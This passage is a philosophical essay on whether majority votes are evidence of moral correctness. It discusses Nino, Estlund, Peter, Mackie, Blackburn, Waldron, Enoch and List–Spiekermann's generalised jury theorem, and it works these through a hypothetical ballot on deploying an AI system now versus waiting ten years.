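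The Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Nino (1991), in *The Epistemological Moral Relevance of Democracy*, asked why people who already know what is right should care how a vote turns out. During Argentina's debate over legalising divorce, he had seen a conservative leader on television recommend a plebiscite and say he saw no reason to abide by the result if it went against the moral law.

Nino replied that people rarely have such knowledge on their own. He held that a moral principle is valid if everyone it might affect would accept it, supposing they were fully impartial, rational and informed. He rejected the rival theory that real discussion creates moral truth, arguing that the participants would then have nothing to discuss. When people argue about whose interests are legitimate, they appeal to principles they already take to be valid. In his view, discussion gives people access to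 moral truth without creating it, and he called this position epistemological constructivism.

He thought discussion was good evidence because people are usually the best judges of their own interests. Someone who reasons alone, however wisely, will probably overlook interests that others would have pointed out. If everyone affected takes part in an open, well-informed debate and they all agree, we can presume they would also have agreed under ideal conditions. When a decision can't wait for unanimity, simple majority rule is the closest substitute, because a stricter rule would let a minority block any change.

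Nino also argued that majority rule pushes people towards impartiality. The losing side can break a bare majority by tempting away a few of its members, so the majority's leaders have a reason to win over as many groups as possible. A 70% majority is therefore more likely to be impartial than a 51% majority, because it has probably had to accommodate more interests. The jury theorem works differently, since it depends on the margin in votes rather than the percentage. It also assumes that voters judge independently, which people who have bargained their way into a coalition do not.

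Nino nevertheless cited Condorcet in support, but he overstated the mathematical result when he wrote that a majority is more likely to be correct than the group's most competent member. That is true if the members are equally competent, or if the group is very large and its average competence is comfortably above one half, but it isn't true in general. For example, if three voters have competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their majority is right with probability 0.79, so they would do better to let the first voter decide.

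His argument has a more serious limitation when we apply it to the example ballot. He warned that a discussion probably won't give due weight to the interests of the people affected if many of them are absent. Most of the people with something at stake in human extinction may not have been born yet, so they can't take part.

In *The Democracy/Contractualism Analogy*, Estlund (2003) makes a similar point against William Nelson, Cohen and Brian Barry, who had suggested that democracies will tend to make just decisions if they resemble the hypothetical agreement that defines justice. Everyone affected takes part in that agreement and anyone can refuse it, whereas real elections give no vote to children, foreigners and future generations, and let a majority override objectors. Estlund's example is a famine that a country could easily prevent. Famines rarely affect more than a few per cent of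 a population, so if all citizens press their own interests, however reasonably, the well-fed majority may do nothing.

He concludes that voters have to ask what justice requires, because the procedure will not produce justice from their separate interests. On the example ballot, they would have to ask what future people could accept. How strong the result is as evidence would then depend on how well they judge that, and Nino's incentives for coalition-building don't particularly help them judge it.

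### Estlund's case against the jury theorem

Estlund calls his theory epistemic proceduralism. Under it, a law is legitimate if it results from a fair procedure that is better than random at finding right answers, and is the best such procedure, on grounds that every reasonable citizen could accept. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), an overview of his book on the subject, Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who thinks the jury made a mistake must not release a convicted prisoner for that reason alone. The verdict binds even if it is wrong, but only because trials have some tendency to get things right. Similarly, people who lose the vote on the example ballot can believe that the majority made a moral mistake and still have a duty to comply.

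The theory requires moral truth, but only in what Estlund calls a minimal sense, in which anyone who thinks gender discrimination is unjust accepts that it is true that it is unjust. Estlund also supposes that some things are unjust regardless of what anyone thinks. This sounds like realism, but his definition of a procedure-independent standard does not require it.

Estlund wants majorities to do better than random, but he rejects the jury theorem as a basis for democratic authority. This is partly because political choices often start with more than two options, and the two that reach the ballot may not be the best. He also argues that voters' competence, meaning each voter's chance of being right, has to be significantly above one half. His illustration understates this difficulty. He describes a group of 1,000 people with competence 0.51 as almost certain to be right, but the probability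 is only about 0.74. It takes around 10,000 such voters to reach 0.98.

More importantly, Estlund doubts that we can assume voters do better than random. People's views are systematic, and if the system is bad, they can be wrong nearly every time. A deeply sexist society might do worse than a coin flip on any question about women. Similarly, if future people matter as much as present ones, an electorate that habitually ignored them would get the example ballot wrong, and by the reverse jury theorem, a larger electorate would be more likely to get it wrong.

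In the earlier paper, Estlund argues that outvoted citizens have no firmer basis for believing that the voters were competent than for believing that the majority was wrong. A calculation partly supports him. Suppose a voter gives option B a 10% chance of being correct and thinks everyone's competence is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.45. If 600 out of 1,000 people then vote for B, she should still give B a 10% chance, and should now think it 90% likely that the voters are worse than random. If she had instead been 80% confident that competence was 0.55, she should raise the chance that B is correct to about 31%. So a large majority can give her a reason to reconsider, contrary to Estlund's suggestion that it may never do so, but the strength of that reason depends on how much she already trusted the voters.

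Estlund has a further objection that would hold even if she trusted them completely. His example is a deck of 1,000 cards, each bearing a moral statement on which you have no firm opinion. You know that 999 of the statements are true. You draw one that reads "Physician-assisted suicide is sometimes morally permissible". Estlund thinks you could consistently grant that the statement is almost certainly true and still decline to accept it, since it may not seem right to you.

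The example shows that probability is a poor substitute for seeing why something is right, but it is less convincing as an objection to using a vote as evidence. Someone choosing between deploying and waiting who accepts that waiting is almost certainly right has an excellent reason to wait, whether or not they understand why it is right. The objection is weaker still for a constructivist. If "right" means what people would agree to under fair conditions, then taking someone's word for what is right seems no stranger than taking their word for any other fact about what people would do.

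Instead of the jury theorem, Estlund relies on discussion among citizens who address questions of justice sincerely, judge arguments fairly and share a conception of justice. The theorem would show that majorities do better than the average citizen. He admits that without it he has no decisive argument for voting over a procedure he calls Queen for a Day, in which a citizen chosen by lot makes each decision.

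He later proposed judging a procedure's reliability by how well it prevents disasters that everyone has reason to avoid, such as war, famine and genocide. Williams objects that people disagree about which events belong on the list. Extinction would surely be on it, yet the check wouldn't help with the example ballot. Humanity has a 98% or 99.5% chance of surviving, depending on which option the voters choose, so its survival would not show that they chose correctly.

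### Peter's process without a standard

Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, argues that a democratic decision can be legitimate without matching an independent standard of correctness. She thinks continued dissent is often how a society discovers what it has overlooked, whereas assuming there is one correct decision makes dissenters look simply mistaken. She borrows four conditions from the philosopher of science Helen Longino: there are public places for criticism, people respond to it, they share public standards for judging it, and nobody's wealth or power gives their opinion extra weight. For Peter, a decision is legitimate if the process that produced it meets these conditions and is also politically fair.

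This avoids the circularity problem, because Peter claims only that such a decision is legitimate, not that it is correct. But jury theorems then no longer apply, so a larger majority is no stronger moral evidence than a smaller one, just as when votes express wants. It is also unclear whether Peter can explain why the process is valuable. Estlund had argued, against theories of this general kind, that if a procedure is good because it recognises better reasons, the reasons must be better by some standard outside the procedure. Longino's conditions don't mention correct outcomes, but it is hard to see why people should respond to criticism unless some criticisms are right.

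Peter has since restored the standard. In *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy* (2016), Peter holds that deliberation aims at accurate belief, and that it has a value of its own where nobody has independent access to the right answer. A town that wants to know whether a planned bridge will be stable should ask its engineer rather than vote. Democracy is appropriate when people who regard one another as equally reliable have argued the matter through and still disagree. Peter allows that a jury theorem may support democracy in those circumstances, as long as the argument for it doesn't assume that somebody already knows which decisions are correct. The example ballot fits this description well, because engineers might be able to supply the figures of 2% and 0.5%, but nobody has comparable authority over how to weigh them against ten years of lost benefits.

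### The example ballot behind a veil of ignorance

The veil of ignorance, which the philosopher Iason Gabriel later recommended for choosing principles for AI, seems well suited to a conflict between generations, because people who did not know which generation they belonged to could not favour their own. But someone has to decide who is behind the veil, and that decision can change the answer to the example ballot.

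For example, suppose that 3% of the people now alive would die during the ten-year wait from diseases that the AI system could have cured. Suppose also that extinction, if it happened, would happen soon and kill everyone, and that the people behind the veil want only the best chance of a full life.

In the first version, the veil covers only people who will in fact exist at some time. Those who turn out to belong to the present generation prefer option A, because their chance of an early death is 2% under A and about 3.5% under option B (0.5% from extinction and nearly 3% from disease). Those who turn out to live later have no opposing reason to prefer B, because they live in a world where extinction did not happen, so the risk did them no harm. The group therefore chooses A, and hiding people's generation from them does nothing to protect the future. Who belongs to the group also depends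 on the decision it is supposed to make, since extinction would remove the later generations.

Now suppose the veil also covers possible people, with nine possible future people for everyone now alive, and that never existing is as great a loss as an early death. Each person behind the veil has a one in ten chance of belonging to the present generation. Option A still carries a 2% chance of losing a full life, because extinction would take it from people in every generation. Under option B the chance falls to about 0.8%, because only one person in ten is exposed to the diseases, so the group chooses B. With these figures, B wins once the possible future people are about as numerous as the people now alive.

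This result depends on treating non-existence as a loss. Many philosophers argue that it isn't one, because there is nobody to suffer it. If they are right, possible people have no stake in the choice and the group returns to option A. Including possible people is also awkward because they would want the world to contain as many lives as possible, even at a much lower standard of living, since each additional life improves their chance of existing.

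The group's attitude to risk also matters. The rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad, often associated with Rawls, gives no reason to prefer either option here, because both might end in extinction.

In Rawls's own version, the people behind the veil are contemporaries who don't know which generation theirs is. He refused to picture them as an assembly of everyone who could ever live. He did assume that they care about their near descendants, which gives them some reason to choose B, but the strength of that reason depends on how much we suppose they care. His theory may not have been built for this question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, it begins with a society "reproducing itself across generations". Rawls takes for granted that there will be later generations and works out what the present one owes them.

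Once its details are filled in, each of these constructions gives an answer that voters could get right or wrong. But it is hard to say which construction determines what is morally right. We can't ask the people behind the veil, because we would first have to know who they are. We could vote on it, but that vote would need its own standard. A realist could say that one construction is correct regardless of what anyone thinks, but it would then be a way of finding moral truths rather than what makes them true. Nino thought the right conditions were already implicit in the way people argue about morality. But his formula refers to everyone who might be affected, and it is unclear whether that includes someone who would otherwise never exist.

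If nothing settles the matter, the constructivist's standard is determinate only relative to a chosen construction, so it is important that voters share one, as Estlund's conditions require. Some voters on the example ballot may be thinking of people now alive and others of everyone who might ever live. A result of 600 to 400 for waiting might then show only that more voters were thinking of possible people. The organisers could word the ballot to ask what people would choose if they did not know their generation and might never exist. A large majority for B would then be evidence about that choice, provided the voters were competent to judge it, but it would give no reason to think that possible people should count.

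## Moral truth without moral facts: expressivism, error theory and compromise (1977 to 2011)

Constructivists can use a jury theorem because they give voters something to be right about, even if it is only what people would agree to under fair conditions. Other philosophers deny that there are moral facts of any kind. Some still call moral judgements true, and have to explain what a majority could be reliable about. The rest give up moral truth and need another reason to hold a vote.

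### Mackie and the missing target

The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave error theory its standard form in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He claimed that ordinary moral judgements purport to describe objective values, which would give people reasons to act regardless of what they wanted. He argued that no such values exist, because they would be unlike anything else in the universe and we would need a special faculty to detect them. He also thought that differences between moral codes make more sense as products of different ways of life than as distorted perceptions of the same values.

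The realist David Enoch agrees with Mackie about what moral judgements purport to do. In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, he tells a joke about a child who is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the only thing wrong with spinach, for the child, is that he dislikes it. Suppose a voter is glad she didn't grow up in a society that welcomes gambles with extinction, because if she had, she would have supported option A, and A is wrong. Her remark isn't funny, which suggests that she doesn't take A's wrongness to depend on her own attitudes.

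Enoch stresses that such tests show only what people aspire to when they make moral claims. Many religious claims pass them too, yet atheism could still be true. In *shameless realism goes robust*, an interview with Marshall, he said that if we can't have robust realism, "error theory is the way to go".

If Mackie is right, nobody can be competent on the example ballot, because neither option is the morally right one. But he allowed that evaluations can be true or false relative to an agreed standard, as when judges grade apples or award prizes at sheepdog trials. An error theorist could therefore apply a jury theorem to a ballot that named its standard. Suppose again that 3% of people now alive would die of curable diseases during the wait. A is the correct answer if the standard is to minimise early deaths among people now alive, and B is correct if it is to minimise the chance of extinction.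 When it is harder to tell which option meets the standard, a large majority could be good evidence of the answer. But voters on the example ballot disagree because they favour different standards, and for Mackie no moral fact makes one standard binding on people who reject it.

### How expressivists recover the word "true"

Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, the best-known recent expressivists, also do without the realist's moral facts, but they don't think ordinary moral judgements are mistaken. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard treats the judgement that waiting is the thing to do as a plan to wait. Blackburn treats moral judgements as expressions of stable attitudes that people stand by and want others to share. His project, which he called quasi-realism, aimed to show that people can earn the right to talk about moral truth even if they have only attitudes to express.

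An expressivist who supports option B can say that B is the correct option and was correct before anybody voted. A minimal notion of truth, like the one Estlund uses, is enough for this. On that notion, "It is true that A is wrong" means no more than "A is wrong", so anyone entitled to say the second is entitled to say the first.

She can even say that A would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. Sinclair (2014), in *On Standing One's Ground*, explains how Blackburn allows for this. On Blackburn's view, our responses explain why we call cruelty wrong, but what makes it wrong is the suffering and everything else that is hideous about it, not our responses. Expressivists read "A would be wrong whatever people thought" as a further moral judgement, which expresses opposition to letting popular approval decide such matters, so they can agree with it. They can therefore affirm all four of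 the requirements that people conflate when they say a jury theorem needs a right answer. The fourth is independence from attitudes, and a realist will think expressivists have changed its meaning.

This is still not enough for a jury theorem. A supporter of option A is equally entitled to say that "A is right" is true. Minimal truth lets each voter call the votes on their own side correct, but it doesn't explain how an undecided voter could treat other people's votes as evidence.

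### Whether an attitude can be probably correct

Calculating what a winning margin shows starts with a prior probability that B is right. If judging B right is a belief, a person can hold it with 40% confidence, but if it is a desire or a plan, it is less clear what the 40% measures.

Non-cognitivists, including expressivists, hold that moral judgements are desire-like attitudes, not beliefs. A natural way for them to explain a voter's confidence is as the strength of her desire. The philosopher Michael Smith objected that moral judgements vary both in confidence and in how serious the wrong is thought to be. One voter may be certain that deploying the system now is slightly worse than waiting, while another thinks deployment is probably fine but might be monstrous. If a desire has only one strength, it can represent how sure a voter is or how much she thinks is at stake, but not both. *Metaethical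 Implications*, by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, reports that even non-cognitivists generally agree that they must explain moral uncertainty, not explain it away.

They have offered several explanations. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, identifies moral doubt with ambivalence, which comes in degrees and can change over time. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that some kinds of non-cognitivism can answer Smith's challenge, and connects it to an older one, the Frege–Geach problem of explaining what moral words mean in sentences that express no approval or disapproval. For example, a person can say "If A is wrong, most voters will say so" without disapproving of A. Sepielli thinks that any non-cognitivism with a chance of solving this problem, and some related ones about probability, can also answer Smith.

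That connection matters for jury theorems because a voter's competence is the chance that she picks B if B is right. An expressivist needs a solution to the Frege–Geach problem even to state the competence condition. If Sepielli is correct, an expressivist with such a solution can also make sense of moral confidence.

In *Moral uncertainty, noncognitivism, and the multi‐objective story* (2022), Robinson and Steele point to a formal analogy between moral uncertainty and decisions with several moral objectives, and argue that it explains how moral uncertainty could be non-cognitive. Suppose a voter gives a weight of 0.6 to the welfare of people now alive and 0.4 to the survival of humanity. Option A scores 8 out of 10 on present welfare and 2 on survival, while B scores 3 and 9. Her weighted total is 5.6 for A and 5.4 for B, so she narrowly favours A. Someone who was 60% confident in a moral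 theory that scored A at 8 and B at 3, and 40% confident in one that scored A at 2 and B at 9, could do the same sum.

The two people seem to differ in how they should respond to a vote. Suppose 101 voters with competence 0.55 choose B by 56 to 45. The person with 40% confidence in the theory that favours B should raise it to about 86%, because the votes are evidence. It is much less obvious that the person with two objectives should now care more than twice as much about the survival of humanity. People who care about both clean air and low taxes don't normally change how much they care about each after reading an opinion poll.

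An expressivist could answer that she does have a reason to rebalance them, because she also has an attitude of humility and favours giving weight to what other thoughtful people favour. She could then use the theorem. But the rule that votes count as evidence would depend on her own attitude, and a voter without that attitude could follow the arithmetic without changing their view.

### Judging competence from inside a morality

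The same difficulty arises when an expressivist asks whether voters are competent. Suppose two observers review how a typical voter judged 20 earlier moral questions. The first agrees with the voter on 12 and puts the voter's competence at 0.6. The second disagrees with the first observer on all 20, so she agrees with the voter on 8 and puts the voter's competence at 0.4. If neither observer has a view on the example ballot, a 600 to 400 vote for B should make the first almost certain that B is right and the second almost certain that it is wrong.

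A realist will say that at least one of them has misjudged the voters. An expressivist can say so too, but only by taking a moral position on the twenty questions herself. In practice the realist has to do the same, so expressivism isn't the source of the circle Williams describes. Expressivists do have a harder time explaining what it would mean for someone's whole moral outlook to be mistaken.

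In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn proposed that true moral judgements belong to the best possible set of attitudes, the one we would reach if we took every opportunity to improve. People improve their attitudes by learning more, imagining other lives more vividly or removing inconsistencies. A voter who favours A can therefore ask whether she would still favour it after such improvements. If the other voters resemble her and have thought carefully, their votes are some evidence about the answer. This seems to be the most promising way for an expressivist to use a jury theorem, since voters can be wrong about how their attitudes would develop. But what counts as an improvement is itself an evaluative question, and voters who start with different attitudes might still disagree after improving them.

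The philosopher Andy Egan argued in 2007 that Blackburn's account also has an odd consequence. If a mistaken attitude is one that its holder would give up after improvement, then nobody can think that one of her own attitudes is mistaken and would survive every improvement, though she can think this of other people's attitudes. On that account, a majority for B gives a supporter of A reason for doubt only if it suggests that her support wouldn't survive improvement.

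Expressivists do better at explaining why voters would be reliable. Enoch told Marshall that his favourite objection to his own view is the coincidence it seems to require between our moral beliefs and independent moral facts. An expressivist doesn't have to explain how voters' beliefs match such facts. She can say that evolution and upbringing led people to favour cooperation, that cooperation is good, and that people therefore tend to favour good things. The claim that cooperation is good just expresses her own attitude.

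But this explanation supports only the attitudes that evolution and upbringing had occasion to shape. People have had long practice in dealing with neighbours and rivals, but almost none in weighing ten years of medical progress against the end of humanity. The explanation therefore gives an expressivist little reason to put voters' competence on the example ballot above one half.

### Reasons to vote when nothing is morally right

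An error theorist can still want a vote. Voting lets people settle a dispute without fighting, and patients, companies and governments can plan around the result. It also gives everyone's preferences equal influence. An error theorist would see the vote as what Robinson, in separate work on AI, calls a compromise solution.

The arguments from peace and predictability don't need moral facts. They are claims about which means serve which ends, and they give reasons to anyone who has those ends. Their weakness is that some people may not share them. A minority that could win a fight, or that cares more about option A than about peace, has no reason of this kind to accept losing the vote.

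Losing voters also have more reason to keep the peace if they expect to win later votes. The example ballot weakens this incentive on both sides. B's supporters would never get another vote if A won and extinction followed, and neither would a patient who died while waiting if B won.

Fairness is harder for an error theorist to invoke. "The losers ought to accept the result because the procedure was fair" is a moral judgement, so on this view it is untrue. Horn considers whether political equality might be an axiom, and quotes the philosopher Everett Hall, who in 1943 proposed as a "frankly ethical postulate" that whatever an individual freely chooses is good, and as good as what anyone else chooses. An error theorist has to reject the postulate as a statement about what is good. She can still adopt equal voting as a rule because she dislikes being treated as an inferior, or fears what others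 would do with unequal power. Fairness is then an arrangement that people want, and it gives those who don't want it no reason to accept the result. An expressivist can sincerely call the vote fair, but in doing so she expresses an attitude that a losing voter may not share.

Murray (2019), an anti-realist, asks in *Philosophy and Constitutional Theory* why anyone's moral beliefs should prevail if nobody can show that theirs are superior. A forum post, *Subjectivism and moral authority*, compares moral conflict on a subjectivist view to a fight between a machine that maximises paperclips and one that maximises staples, in which the universe isn't "rooting" for either. Like Kelsen's relativism, this view gives no more reason to favour the majority than the stronger side.

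### Waldron on who should decide

Moral facts might not settle who should decide either. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued this in "The Irrelevance of Moral Objectivity" (1992) and again in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He opposes letting judges strike down legislation for violating rights, a power that people often assume would be easier to justify if there were moral facts for judges to find.

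As Murray reconstructs the argument, Waldron says that a judge who overrules a legislature imposes a belief about the moral facts if moral realism is true, and a preference if it is false. But legislators and voters have beliefs or preferences of their own. Unless we can tell whose beliefs are more accurate, it is as arbitrary for a few people to impose their beliefs on everyone else as to impose their preferences. So the existence of moral facts makes no difference to whether the judge should have this power.

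Estlund describes Waldron's central thesis more broadly, as the claim that reasonable disagreement is so wide and deep that political legitimacy can't rest on any tendency of political decisions to be good or just. That thesis would rule out using a jury theorem to justify majority rule, even if a realist could show that the theorem's conditions were met.

Murray doubts that Waldron's argument is coherent. If Waldron means that no realist has offered an account of how to tell which moral beliefs are accurate, he is wrong, since utilitarians, among others, have offered one. If he means that every such account fails, he is attacking realism in order to show that it is irrelevant. Murray accepts that Waldron could reply that he isn't denying moral facts, only that we have a successful way to discover them, but doubts that this reply fits Waldron's other work. In 1998 Waldron counted himself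 among the anti-realists, and a year later he wrote that surely some views about justice are true.

That may be a fair complaint about Waldron, but it doesn't damage the argument. A truth that neither side can demonstrate to the other is a poor basis for authority, whatever Waldron believed in 1998. The argument is more vulnerable to evidence about reliability. If a realist had good evidence that voters' competence was above one half, she would have a reason to let the majority decide, and if it was below one half, a reason not to. Moral facts would then matter to who should decide. Waldron's conclusion holds only if people disagree about voters' competence as much as about the options, which they probably do on the example ballot. He also needs a reason to prefer the majority's opinion to anyone else's. His reason is that voting respects people as equals, but a critic can dispute that value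 too.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters choose option B, and a company run by some of the other 400 deploys the system anyway because its directors are sure A is right. On Waldron's view, being right would not entitle them to deploy it, since B's supporters could have claimed the same entitlement if they had lost. Like Estlund's outvoted citizens, the 400 can comply and still believe the majority was wrong.

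### Enoch on standing firm

Enoch thinks that moral facts do affect how people should treat one another when they disagree. He first made the argument in *How Objectivity Matters* (2010) and developed it in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). In one example, two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to see a film and the other to play tennis. It would be wrong for either to insist. They should toss a coin or find another solution that gives their preferences equal weight. Enoch calls this principle Impartiality.

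In another example, two people have to agree on how to run an experiment. One of them sees nothing wrong with a method that would cause dogs serious pain, and the other is entitled to refuse to compromise. As Sinclair sets it out, Enoch's argument from this contrast is that if expressivism were true, moral conflicts would be conflicts of preference, and it would be wrong to stand firm in them. But standing firm sometimes isn't wrong, so expressivism is false. Enoch makes the same argument against theories on which moral truths depend on our responses. He limits the argument to cases in which the disagreement itself doesn't undermine a person's justification for her view, and in which standing firm has no seriously bad consequences.

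If the example ballot is only a clash of preferences, Impartiality requires the losing 400 to accept an impartial settlement, but that settlement doesn't have to be majority rule. A coin toss would also be impartial, and so would a lottery that gave option A a 40% chance. When two people can afford only one scoop of ice cream and disagree about chocolate and vanilla, Enoch suggests strawberry, and the equivalent here might be a five-year wait. Majority rule satisfies the most people, 600 against an average of 520 for the lottery and 500 for the coin toss. Defending majority rule on that ground is close to Kelsen's argument, and it needs the further premise that the number of satisfied people matters most.

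If there is a moral fact about option A, the 400 might be allowed to stand firm, provided they are right and better justified than the majority. But Enoch's two conditions limit what they could do. Deploying the system in secret could have terrible consequences. The vote may also weaken their justification. By the jury theorem, a realist who believes that voters are competent must treat a majority of 200 against her as strong evidence that she is wrong, so she can lose the permission to stand firm that realism seemed to give her. A realist with good reason to distrust the voters keeps that permission.

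Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, give a reply that an expressivist can accept. They argue that whether someone may stand firm depends on how important it is for her to get her way, not on whether the dispute is about facts. They change Enoch's first example so that the friends are volunteering, and disagree morally about whether it is better to help an amateur film society or to teach tennis to troubled teenagers. Insisting seems as unreasonable as before. They also imagine a couple who share their meals, where the husband wants to start eating shrimp and the wife refuses. She may stand firm whether she thinks eating shrimp is wrong or merely finds it disgusting, because a veto over what we eat is more important than being able to eat anything we like.

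Importance doesn't settle the example ballot, however, because the stakes are high on both sides. The 400 can point to people who will die waiting for treatment, and the 600 can point to the extra 1.5 percentage points of extinction risk.

Sinclair replies that moral attitudes, as expressivists understand them, are not mere preferences. People endorse them on reflection, resist changing them, care deeply about them and hope to persuade others to share them. He calls such attitudes "serious negotiating concerns". He imagines two countries that both claim a small river island central to their national identities. No fact settles whose claim is better, yet neither country has to let a coin toss decide who gets the island. Refusing may also give them time to find a better solution. By this reasoning, neither the 400 nor the 600 have to give way. But while both sides hold out, there is no agreement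 to deploy the system, so a prolonged deadlock would give the 600 what they wanted.

In a review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, Sepielli suggests that impartial solutions may be appropriate in moral conflicts too, but that impartiality means something different there. The dog example shows how this could work, since a coin toss treats the two experimenters equally but ignores the dog, which has more to lose than either of them. A vote that is impartial among the 1,000 voters likewise ignores people without a vote, so each side can claim to be standing firm for them, the 600 for future generations and the 400 for sick children.

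## What is correct for each voter: interests, majorities and mixed motives (1986 to 2016)

Even an error theorist can think that some votes are mistakes. A patient with a treatable cancer might vote for option B because she wrongly believes that the AI system would do nothing for cancer. Her vote is a mistake by her own standards, whether or not there are moral truths. A healthy neighbour who also votes for B may have made no mistake. If voters can be right or wrong in this way, a jury theorem might apply even when no option is correct for everyone.

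### From one truth to many

The political scientist Nicholas Miller (1986), in *Information, Electorates, and Democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to electorates with conflicting interests. Jurors at a trial all seek the same verdict, but in Miller's electorates one option serves some voters and the other serves the rest, and any voter may misjudge which one serves them. Miller judges such an electorate by how often it produces the result it would have produced if all its voters had known their own interests.

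The philosopher Alvin Goldman broadened the idea in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). As Baurmann and Brennan explain in *What Should the Voter Know?* (2009), Goldman started from the view that democracy should promote citizens' ends. Voters should therefore ask which of two candidates would "produce a better outcome set from my point of view". An outcome set is everything that results from a politician's term in office, such as employment, crime and the quality of the environment. Goldman argues that if all voters know the true answer to their own question, majority rule guarantees that most of them get the outcome set they prefer, and that if enough of them know it, this result is highly probable.

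Goldman allowed for altruistic ends as well as selfish ones. On the example ballot, option A might be correct for a voter because it would save her life, or because she cares most about people now alive and A does more for them. In both cases "correct" means correct from her point of view, and B may be correct from someone else's.

In 2016 Christian List and Kai Spiekermann recast Goldman's thesis as a generalised jury theorem. They replaced Condorcet's single truth with voter-specific truths, correct answers that may differ between voters. A voter's competence is then the probability that she picks the option correct for her.

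### Deriving the result

Let q be the share of voters for whom A is correct, and let B be correct for the rest. Every voter has competence p, and the votes are independent once we know which option is correct for whom. A then gets votes from two groups. Voters for whom A is correct, and who realise it, make up a share q · p of the electorate. Voters for whom B is correct, but who choose A by mistake, make up a share (1 − q) · (1 − p). The expected vote for A is the sum of the two:

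q · p + (1 − q) · (1 − p) = 0.5 + 2(q − 0.5)(p − 0.5).

When q is 1, A is correct for everyone and its expected share of the vote is p, as in Condorcet's theorem. When q and p are both 0.6, A's expected share is 52%, with 36% coming from people who are right and 16% from people who are wrong. A then wins with probability about 0.66 among 101 voters and 0.90 among 1,001, and almost certainly among 10,001. If A were correct for everyone, 101 voters with the same competence would choose it with probability 0.98. Conflicting interests make a small electorate much less reliable because A's expected lead depends on the product of two small numbers.

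The formula also shows that we cannot infer from the vote share alone how many voters A suits or how competent they are. If A suits 60% of voters and their competence is 0.6, we would expect 52% to vote for A. We would expect the same share if A suits everyone and competence is only 0.52, or if A suits 52% and nobody makes mistakes. The expected share is also 52% if A suits only 40% and competence is 0.4, because both brackets are then negative and their product is positive. This last case is a version of the reverse jury theorem, in which a large electorate whose members usually mistake their own interests will almost certainly choose what suits the minority.

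Competence may also differ between the two groups. Goodin and Spiekermann (2014), in *Epistemic Solidarity as a Political Strategy*, consider a large population in which the "Masses" outnumber the "Elites" by five to one, but each member of the Elites has a 0.7 chance of voting in their own interests. The option that serves the Masses is then likely to win only if their competence is above 0.54. With 100 people in the Masses, 21 in the Elites and a Mass competence of 0.51, its chance of winning is 28%. Goodin and Spiekermann suggest that the Masses should first hold a ballot among themselves and then all vote for the winner, which would raise the chance to 58%. But people can do this only if they already know who shares their interests.

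The example ballot could easily have this kind of imbalance. Seriously ill people probably know more clearly what they would gain from deployment than healthy people know what they would gain from a slightly lower risk. If A suits 40% of voters, who have competence 0.8, and B suits the other 60%, who have competence 0.55, A's expected share of the vote is 59%.

### Do voters know what suits them?

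Some evidence suggests that voters can judge how well politicians serve voters' existing aims. In *Testing Epistemic Democracy's Claims for Majority Rule*, Berger and Sales assumed that nearly all voters want economic growth and studied how it affects American presidential elections. In survey data, the party in office got more votes when after-tax income grew faster. The effect almost vanished once Berger and Sales controlled for voters' beliefs about the economy, which suggests that growth wins votes by changing those beliefs. Their model implies that random beliefs would have reversed the popular vote result in at least five elections between 1980 and 2016.

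These are correlations, and they concern recent changes in income that people could see around them. Voters facing the example ballot have to judge something nobody has experienced. They accept the figures for extinction, but a voter could still misjudge her own chance of falling ill in the next ten years, or how she would feel about the delay if she did. Baurmann and Brennan point out that even voters who knew exactly which outcomes a candidate would produce could not be sure how they would later evaluate those outcomes. So it is unclear whether competence would be above one half on this ballot, even if the correct answer is just whatever suits the voter.

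### What the majority probably got

If competence is above one half and roughly equal in both groups, a majority for A in a large electorate is evidence that A suits more voters than B does. A's supporters can say this without being moral realists, since it concerns only the voters' own ends. It also goes beyond the claim that more people wanted A, because people may be mistaken on polling day about what A would do for them.

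It doesn't follow that A is morally right, or even that it does the most good for the voters. Suppose again that 3% of people now alive would die of curable diseases during the wait, but that the risk is unequal. Among 1,000 voters, 100 each have a 25.5% chance of dying from these diseases and the other 900 each have a 0.5% chance. Assume also that any extinction would come soon and that everyone votes only for their own survival. B is correct for the 900 because it lowers their chance of an early death from 2% to about 1%, but A is correct for the 100 because B would raise their chance from 2% to about 26%.

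B is therefore better for nine voters in ten, but we should expect about 35 early deaths among the 1,000 under B and only 20 under A. Counting what is correct for each voter gives a gain of one percentage point the same weight as a loss of 24.

The 100 could also complain that the vote was unfair. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined an overcrowded lifeboat that will sink unless someone goes overboard. He thought it would be unfair to choose the victim by majority vote, since friendships and grudges would decide who drowned, and that drawing lots would be fairer. In *A Majority in the Lifeboat*, Waldron agrees about the lifeboat but denies that the example discredits majority decisions in general. The passengers might disagree about whether to draw lots or to sacrifice whoever is least likely to survive anyway. Waldron sees nothing silly or unfair in debating these principles and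 then voting on them, which is closer to what legislatures do.

The example ballot is also a vote on a general policy, but if the 900 know which 100 people are ill and vote only for their own survival, they come close to voting on whom to throw overboard. The same problem could arise in Waldron's lifeboat if everyone can already see which passenger is weakest. His defence works better when voters are trying to choose a fair principle, or don't yet know whom it will hurt.

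People without a vote are in a still weaker position. List and Spiekermann accept that there is a correct outcome for the electorate as a whole, but only in a derivative sense, because it depends on the voter-specific truths and therefore on who the voters are. For example, A might suit 600 of 1,000 voters and B the other 400. If the country lowers the voting age and adds 300 healthy teenagers, and B suits 270 of them, then A suits only 630 of 1,300 voters. The correct outcome for the electorate changes from A to B, although the options and their effects are the same.

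This standard is still procedure-independent, but it doesn't meet the stricter condition in Dietrich and Spiekermann's encyclopedia entry, that correctness must not depend on who takes part. One remedy would be to count what is correct for everyone affected, whether or not they can vote. The result would be good evidence only if the voters were a fair sample of those people. Today's voters aren't a fair sample of future generations, who would gain nothing from curing current patients but would lose everything if humanity died out.

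### The premise that voters did not vote on

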